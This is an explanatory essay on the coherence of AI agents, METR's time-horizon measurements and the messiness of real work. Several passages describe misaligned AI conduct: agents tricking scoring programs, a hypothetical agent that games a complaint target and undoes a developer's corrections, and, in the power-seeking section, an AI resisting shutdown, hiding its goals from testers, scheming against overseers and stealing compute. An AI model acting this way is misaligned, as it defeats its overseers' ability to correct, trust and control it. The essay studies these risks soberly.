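# Clean benchmark tasks, messy real work and the coherence of AI agents

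## Why the coherence of AI agents matters and how it is judged

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent booking a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and, if the card fails, reads the error message and tries again.

Researchers mostly judge AI agents by test tasks with a clear right answer, and agents have become good at long ones. They do worse when the work is vague, when it changes partway through, or when people decide whether the result is good enough. This difference matters to employers, who want to know what work they can hand over. It also matters to people who worry that an AI might come to pursue goals its makers never wanted. Such an AI would have to stick with its project for a long time in the messier conditions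 outside tests. This ability is called coherence, and much of the evidence about whether an AI could have it comes from test tasks.

### Agents, harnesses and clean tasks

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result; a set of tools; a way of managing the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once; and controls, such as limits and checks. In the travel example, the model picks the 9:40 flight. The harness passes the click to the website, shows the model the resulting page, drops old pages when the window fills up, and halts before any payment above the customer's limit.

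The harness complicates any judgement about what a model can do. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that a better harness lets the same model finish measurably longer tasks. It describes separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe a harness in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks. Another agent then built the features one at a time and left files to carry context into the next session. If that system stays on course for six hours, the task list is part of the reason.

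A clean task is self-contained and fully specified, and a program can check the result. An example is converting 400 customer addresses to a new postal format so that a checking script accepts every line. Organizing an office move is messy work because nobody has defined the desired result, the landlord changes the date, two departments want the same room, and cancelling the old internet contract too early can't be undone.

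METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes measurements of AI agents in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks it uses are clean by design, to be fair to the agents and to the human experts the agents are compared with. METR warns that most jobs, unlike these tasks, involve other people, and that no algorithm can score success at them.

### What coherence is, and what it is easy to confuse with

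Coherence means keeping many actions directed at one goal over time, despite setbacks and changing circumstances. Chen and colleagues define it similarly, as consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Because the representation can evolve, an agent that books a train after the airline cancels the flight is still coherent, but one that forgets which city the customer wanted to reach is not.

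The term is not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, has one scale for whether a system keeps its goals over time and a separate scale, under the name "coherence", for whether its reasoning is rational and internally consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a statistical measure. They run a model repeatedly on the same problem and split its error into two parts:

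Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance, so its incoherence is 1. This measure is useful for understanding mistakes, but it compares separate runs, so a model could score badly even if each run is coherent on its own.

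Skill at single steps is easy to mistake for coherence. Chen and colleagues point out that models which solve very hard problems in one go still lose track of earlier decisions on long jobs, or say a job is done when it is only half finished. Part of the reason is that small error rates compound. If a job has a hundred steps, each step goes right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes about 37% of the time. In real work, mistakes can often be fixed, and an agent that notices and corrects them can finish the job even if it makes them much more often. Single-step tests can't measure this ability to recover.

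In an experiment with simulated share trading, most of the newer AI agents tested made sensible individual purchases, but their portfolios as a whole did not serve their goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulation to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used it to test newer models. In one version, the agent had to favour low-emission companies for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, traded for those 32 steps and the first ten after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable shares. However, they kept the old low-emission holdings, although the instructions explicitly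 required them to use the whole budget.

Reliability, meaning success every time, is a property of a set of runs, while coherence can be judged in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one component of reliability by taking an agent's success rate p on each task over repeated attempts and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This matters less for coherence than it may seem, because an agent that completes a week-long project only one time in three is unreliable but still needs as much coherence in the successful run as anyone else who completes the project.

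Running for a long time is also different from being coherent. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, covers agents whose tasks last days or weeks and the engineering that lets them survive failures. One of its headings is "Durable is not the same as correct", and one problem that remains is that the world changes while the agent waits. A coherent agent may also need very little time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate (usually 50%). The time horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

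### Two hard cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent spends four days making the complaint form harder to use. It hides the link, adds compulsory fields, and restores these changes when a web developer removes them. By the definition above, this agent is highly coherent. Having the wrong target is a separate defect, which the agent's coherence makes worse.

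The trading simulation produced a milder failure. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the standing instructions to favour low emissions and let them continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They failed to follow the new instructions, but their trades still had a clear aim. The researchers could not tell whether the models had missed the change or disregarded it.

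So whether an agent seems coherent depends on which goal the observer has in mind, and the agent's goal can be hard to know. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let researchers measure what an AI system's goals are. When an agent books the wrong flight, its operator already asks what it was trying to do, but there is no rigorous way to answer yet. The invitation offers the time horizon as a stopgap.

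The other hard case is an agent that solves a thousand unrelated mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour. This adds up to a thousand hours of human work, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one problem without speaking to each other. METR's prototypical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This kind of task requires coherence because later steps depend on earlier ones.

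The case is harder to judge if the thousand pieces belong together. A planner could cut one large project into small parts, give each to a fresh agent and assemble the results. The coherence of the whole system would then lie in the plan and in whatever keeps the plan up to date, and no single agent would need much of it.

### The argument that makes coherence a safety question

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the worry about power-seeking AI into six premises: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful, make plans, and understand the uses of power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the deployed systems seek power and do great damage; (5) the problem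 grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six are true at roughly 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

Much of Carlsmith's argument depends on agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system does agentic planning, in Carlsmith's sense, if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives and then carries them out, as a person does when planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict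 roughly what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its planning. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

Planning and strategic awareness together create a danger that neither creates alone. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a strategically aware planner has some reason to seek them whatever its final aim. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An agent with an unwanted objective and an understanding of power would work against the people trying to stop it.

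None of this requires much coherence yet. Carlsmith says that the planner's objectives need not be long-term or constant across circumstances, and that planning for a single action is enough. A 2025 essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, adds a condition that Carlsmith calls "adequate execution coherence". The AI's later behaviour has to be consistent enough that it carries out the plan it chooses now instead of giving way to other priorities. People often fail at this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. The AI also needs some patience. If it cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, it might not have time to steal extra computing power, so that power may be of no use to it.

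The argument therefore requires coherence, but a coherent AI need not be dangerous. The AI must also prefer going rogue to its best alternative, given the chance of failure and whatever it would have to do along the way. Carlsmith thinks it much less clear that this condition will hold, but he expects planning and coherence by default because companies are building them on purpose. An AI needs both to do a week-long coding project or run a firm.

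Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory" that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a mind grows more complex. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of this theory on leading models from summer 2025. They found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This share did not consistently rise or fall with model size. They take these results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

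That is a real consideration, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the theory's name suggests. The measure describes the make-up of errors but not how often they occur. A model whose mistakes are all random but rare could still stay on course for a very long time between them.

### From assigned tasks to unwanted goals

Here, a misaligned project is a course of action that an AI pursues toward an end its developers and users do not want. The natural way to test whether an AI could sustain one is to watch it try, but an agent given a bad goal by an experimenter is following instructions when it pursues that goal. An AI that already had such a goal might have reason to hide it during a test, and letting it act freely to see how far it gets would risk the harm that researchers want to avoid. The measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* does not solve this problem because it needs a well-defined target.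 Hägele and colleagues say that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals.

Tests of goal drift measure whether agents keep pursuing an assigned goal. Arike and colleagues wrote that the risk from scheming, in which an AI deceives its overseers to pursue its own goal, rises substantially once a model can follow a deceptive goal coherently over a long period. All the agents they tested drifted. Menon and colleagues likewise say that agents' inability to hold on to goals currently limits the danger from deception. Yet in their basic test, 30 steps of trading under pressure to abandon profit, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. Many of those models did drift when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. This limit on deception seems to be weakening in the simplest setting and persisting in some messier ones, though following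 an assigned goal for 30 simulated steps is very different from carrying out a misaligned project.

People have to infer how well an AI would pursue a goal of its own from how agents do on assigned tasks, especially long, clean ones. The scores may overstate this ability, because a clean task has a stated goal and a definite end, while a misaligned project might have neither and also require secrecy. The scores may also understate it, because an agent can fail an assignment when the harness is poor or when it lacks background that any employee would have, and neither failure shows that it can't stick to a goal. Judging people by their assigned work can lead to both errors. A student with perfect marks may be unable to organise a summer of independent research, and a clerk who never finishes a report may keep up a careful embezzlement for years.

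The scores are also becoming less informative at the top. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The full title of its latest update, cited here as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

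## What a time horizon measures

A benchmark score of 62% means little to someone who does not know how hard the questions were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a more familiar unit. At a 50% success rate, GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes.

How much such numbers reveal about an agent's coherence depends on how METR turns test runs into minutes.

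### From tasks to pass rates

METR draws its tasks from three sets. The first has single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The second, HCAST, has software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. In one that takes people 56 minutes, they write a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The third, RE-Bench, has machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The first version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks in all.

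Next, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours.

Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. METR says this is because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but the rule excludes almost half the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. The study also had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so the researchers estimated those lengths themselves.

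Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR's current procedure uses six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly what the human experts achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

### From pass rates to a horizon

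At this point METR has, for each agent, a pass rate on every task and a human time for every task. It fits a curve through them:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time people need for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t has to double to reach h, so it is 1 for a task half as long as the horizon and −1 for a task twice as long. The slope β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability of success is one half.

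For each agent separately, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a larger family. In a family of 16, each task has a quarter of the weight of a task that stands alone. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the size of β but not the curve.

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of h = 10 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. The 80% horizon is the t at which σ equals 0.8, so the number inside σ must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 10 hours 2.31 times gives about 2 hours. This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

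A second invented agent has the same 10-hour horizon but a flatter slope, β = 0.3. The formula predicts these success rates for the two agents:

| Length of task for a person | β = 0.6 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 35% |

The second agent's 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. It is worse than the first agent on tasks shorter than 10 hours and better on longer ones, even though the two have the same headline horizon. The first agent is the better choice for routine work, but the second is more worrying for someone concerned that an agent might occasionally complete a very long task.

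The slope also affects the horizon itself, so better results on short tasks can shorten the 50% horizon. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest measured horizon, as if it had passed every run on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so when a strong agent fails a few trivial tasks, the curve has to be flatter to fit those failures, and a flatter curve reaches the 50% mark later. Without the failures the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

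The same two numbers determine both horizons, so the 80% horizon is not really a second measurement. Better results on very hard tasks can lower it. A suite of this size cannot measure horizons at higher success rates. Thomas Kwa, in a note on limitations for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of defects, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

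### How to read a ten-hour horizon

An agent with a time horizon of ten hours would usually work for much less than ten hours, since agents tend to finish tasks much sooner than people do. METR attributes this speed partly to agents taking fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go what a person would write, test and rewrite, and it has to look up less.

An agent with a ten-hour time horizon is likely to pass some ten-hour tasks consistently and fail others consistently, rather than have an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.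 In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across the whole data set, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs at the predicted success rates.

An agent's success must therefore depend in good part on something other than task length, and there are many tasks at which an agent will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. This makes agents more useful than a 50% success rate sounds, if someone can tell in advance which tasks they can do reliably.

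A time horizon also depends on whose working time it is measured in. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who knows it well. To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. The set was too small to give a general conversion rate, but an employer comparing an agent with experienced staff should expect a much shorter horizon.

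An agent with a ten-hour horizon also can't necessarily take over all the parts of a job that take less than ten hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are expensive or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can hand over. Kwa expects that even if the agent then needs help half as often, its failures will be more complicated and each will take longer to fix. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

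Finally, the ten-hour horizon is for software tasks. When METR measured horizons in other fields, those in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. He also put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In some fields, the time a task takes a human may be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which is built from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the models' success, although price should reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

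*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not constants of the model. That seems right, because an agent's horizon varies with the kind of task. The 40-fold gap for screen work is weak evidence about coherence, since an agent that misreads a button will fail however well it remembers its goal.

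### Time Horizon 1.1 and its ceiling

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, uses the same method with 228 tasks: 66 single-step tasks, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. METR enlarged the suite because it was running short of tasks longer than two hours. Long tasks are still scarce, and none is longer than 30 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the data included 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. An interval that wide means that the estimate depends heavily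 on which long tasks are in the sample.

A few tasks that suit one model's strengths can add several hours to its time horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but all five RE-Bench tasks are public. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed almost all. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR regards the scores as legitimate and guesses that the model is unusually good at problems where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher.

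The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, so most of them are probably shorter than their labels. One rough correction for this bias lowers the horizons of the best models of early 2026 by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

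METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The warning follows from the formula, because METR needs tasks that an agent often fails to locate the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours, an agent that could manage 50-hour tasks and one that could manage 500-hour tasks might have almost the same record, and METR would have to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data.

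### A firm trend and loose numbers

METR has always put more weight on the trend than on any single horizon. In the original study, the leading models' horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has since been faster, and Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November 2026.

A reanalysis from the end of that month supports this order of priorities. METR's method treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), instead carried the uncertainty about human times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in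 either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

It is not surprising that the trend survives. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. The trend changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The public data can't settle this. The known corrections also have opposite effects. Counting failed attempts makes horizons longer, while allowing for exaggerated lengths among the longest tasks makes the best models' horizons shorter. Nobody has a good reason to be confident about whether the measured horizons are too long or too short overall, or by how much.

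A well-established trend is also compatible with quite different futures. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether each doubling of human time on METR's scale makes tasks harder for AIs by the same amount. They used the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AIs in general, then compared this difficulty with human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rises about evenly with each doubling of human time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. On all twelve measures they tried, their curves relating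 difficulty to human time predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a baseline that assumes an even rise throughout.

The direct correction is small for today's agents. The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, those of the GPT-4 era, and the baseline and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data. Longer tasks are a greater concern, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again between, say, a week and two months, a modest improvement could carry agents across that range and look like a huge leap. If it rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall even while agents keep improving.

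Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without reference to hours, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's graph. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. This may mean that METR's graph shows well how capable the models are at such tasks, but that the hours on its axis are less reliable than the order and spacing of the points.

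### What a long horizon implies about coherence

METR requires that a task not split into independent pieces, so success on a long task is evidence of coherence. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes software that would take a person more than eight hours to build, it has kept many actions directed at one goal, at least in that run.

Some direct evidence suggests that time horizons are growing partly because agents are becoming more coherent. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model released a year later. The agent kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the GPT-4 failures, but in only 2 of the o1 failures. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to o1, which failed on harder tasks because it had already solved the easier ones. Still, an agent that stops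 repeating a failed action and tries another approach has gained an ability that matters for long projects of any kind.

The researchers also credit better reasoning and better use of tools, which can lengthen a horizon without any gain in coherence. Knowledge can do the same. One eight-hour task in the suite is to write special code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A contractor who rarely writes such code may spend much of the day reading manuals. A model that doesn't need to look up that information skips the reading, which may leave a fairly short chain of decisions. The human hours overstate how long the agent had to stay on course, by an amount that varies from task to task.

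The curve might also show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If agents that get through the first hours become less and less likely to fail, that would be a sign of robust coherence. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give each agent a half-life like that of a radioactive element. Later fits to METR's data seemed to show the risk falling as a task goes on, and Ord revised his view.

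Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, suit an agent well, and it has a 1% risk of ruining them in each hour. The other half suit it badly, and the risk is 50% in each hour. Overall success is then about 75% on one-hour tasks, 51% on four-hour tasks and 46% on eight-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but it appears to fall because success drops by 25 percentage points in the first hour and only 5 in the last four. By four hours the agent has ruined nearly all the tasks that suit it badly, so nearly all its successes are on the others. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it often is in METR's results, the same curve can come from risks that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

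Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these cases, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check one at a time. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer version, so it may be due more to a crowded prompt than to weaker pursuit of the goal. Either way, long tasks add a difficulty that is absent from a series of short ones. METR's success rates on long tasks already include this difficulty, up to the lengths that METR can test, but they don't show how it grows beyond those lengths.

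Beyond those lengths, METR's rule against splitting also becomes harder to apply. Cotra argues that the longer human work takes, the more easily it divides into pieces. Nobody could sensibly split the debugging of one failing test among several people. A simple browser game that takes a day has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from a written design and a division of labour, and a project of several years nearly always needs both. Cotra can think of few tasks that inherently take a year. Her best candidate is a mathematician's year-long struggle with one hard conjecture before breaking through.

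If Cotra is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some planning and keeping records while others do the tasks. She doubts this would work completely, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that isn't written in the task list. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough that they could keep far more thorough records than human teams do. She thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects, though she says it is unclear how far it will go.

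A time horizon of up to about a day of human work is fair evidence that a single agent can keep track of the parts of a complicated problem. A horizon of a hundred hours or more might instead reflect a good system of notes and handovers, in which no agent remembers much. Such a system could still pursue one goal for months, but it would have different weak points because its coherence would depend on records that someone could read, lose or alter.

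One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that projects that can be split among many people would not count as long ones. That measure still wouldn't specify how much help the agent may have. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or could do the whole project with no guidance. METR's suite has no tasks in which an agent interacts with a person, so he says the question has no right answer for now.

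## What makes real work messy

Kwa and colleagues list five differences between METR's tasks and real work. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no people or other agents. Few of them depend on a scarce resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. The researchers turned these differences and some others into 16 yes-or-no factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it.

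### The sixteen factors

The table groups the factors and applies them to the two jobs described earlier, the address conversion and the office move.

| Group | Factors | Addresses | Office move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear success | People judge part of the result; the instructions leave real doubt about what counts; a result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless; the agent has no ready way to check its work | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
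| Irreversible mistakes | The agent can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake could lower the final score for good | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Limited resources | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Changing surroundings | Things change even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other actors | Opponents exploit the agent's weaknesses; the agent has to coordinate others, or several processes, in real time | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
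| Missing information | The agent has to find out things it could not know in advance; an unusual constraint makes the task hard | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Real origin | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Changes to the agent | The agent has to alter itself or build itself a tool; it has to become better at tasks in general | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **11** |

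In the office move, success is unclear in every way. Staff will judge the result, and nobody has said how to trade disruption against money. The desks could all arrive on time but in a layout that makes work impossible, and the organiser can't run a script beforehand to check whether the plan is good.

Some factors are defined more strictly than their names suggest. A task has the irreversible-mistakes factor only if a fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the job. Cancelling the old internet contract too early probably qualifies. The landlord doesn't count as an opponent, and the move doesn't count as a novel situation, because companies often move.

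Such disagreements are common. Two contractors and one researcher labelled METR's tasks, and other people might have labelled them quite differently. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who works at METR, mentions a colleague who would call none of the tasks messy. A program scores every task, and each comes with instructions on what to do, whereas much of the challenge in real work is finding out what to do.

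The factors also largely miss context, meaning what experienced employees know about a project that isn't in the task description. One of the changes to METR's own software that took contractors so long was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024, failed in about 30 attempts. The models had the knowledge of the tools that contractors often lacked, but they seemed to handle the larger context of a working codebase poorly.

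### Mess without length or difficulty

Messy jobs are often long and hard as well, but mess, length and difficulty can occur separately.

A task can be long without being difficult or messy. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes about 10,000 small multiplications and could fill a working day, but a patient twelve-year-old could do it, and a calculator program can check the answer. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tests roughly this kind of length in agents by giving them tasks with more and more goals. The average share of goals that agents completed fell from 90.4% at the smallest workload to 46.8% at the largest. Agents increasingly stopped with plenty of work and plenty of tool calls left. The extra goals may also have made the tasks messier, but quantity seems to be a problem of its own.

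A task can be difficult without being long or messy. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, gives the example of solving a simple differential equation. People who can do it need a couple of minutes, about as long as most people need to multiply 67 by 34, but far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave this sort of difficulty out of its measure. He said in late 2025 that models could already answer questions that very few people can, but still often failed at chores slightly harder than booking a flight.

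Sending a confidential file to one of two colleagues called Anna takes ten seconds and no expertise. But if the request doesn't say which Anna, the sender has to guess and can't unsend the file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar case, in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. The harm depended on the only two actions that changed anything in the outside world, which were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

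Tasks that are easy for people can also be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 44.4% of the tasks that people expected to be easy were hard for agents. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up window, which a person does without thinking.

### What METR found in 2025

Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which were all their tasks except the single-step ones. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

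To separate mess from length, they took each HCAST task and subtracted the success rate that its length predicts from the rate they observed. They then fitted a straight line to these differences:

Observed success − predicted success = a − 0.081 × messiness score

Here a is a constant. The coefficient of −0.081 means that each additional factor went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Suppose two tasks take people equally long, one has two factors and the other has five. If agents pass the first 60% of the time, the line puts them at about 36% on the second. (Another appendix defines the difference as a fraction of the predicted rate. On that definition each factor would cost 8.1% of the prediction, or about 5 points out of 60.)

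The fit has an R² of 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length doesn't explain. That is a substantial share for a crude score that gives an irreversible mistake the same weight as a need to look something up. The rest could come from expertise, perception, luck or kinds of mess that the factors don't cover.

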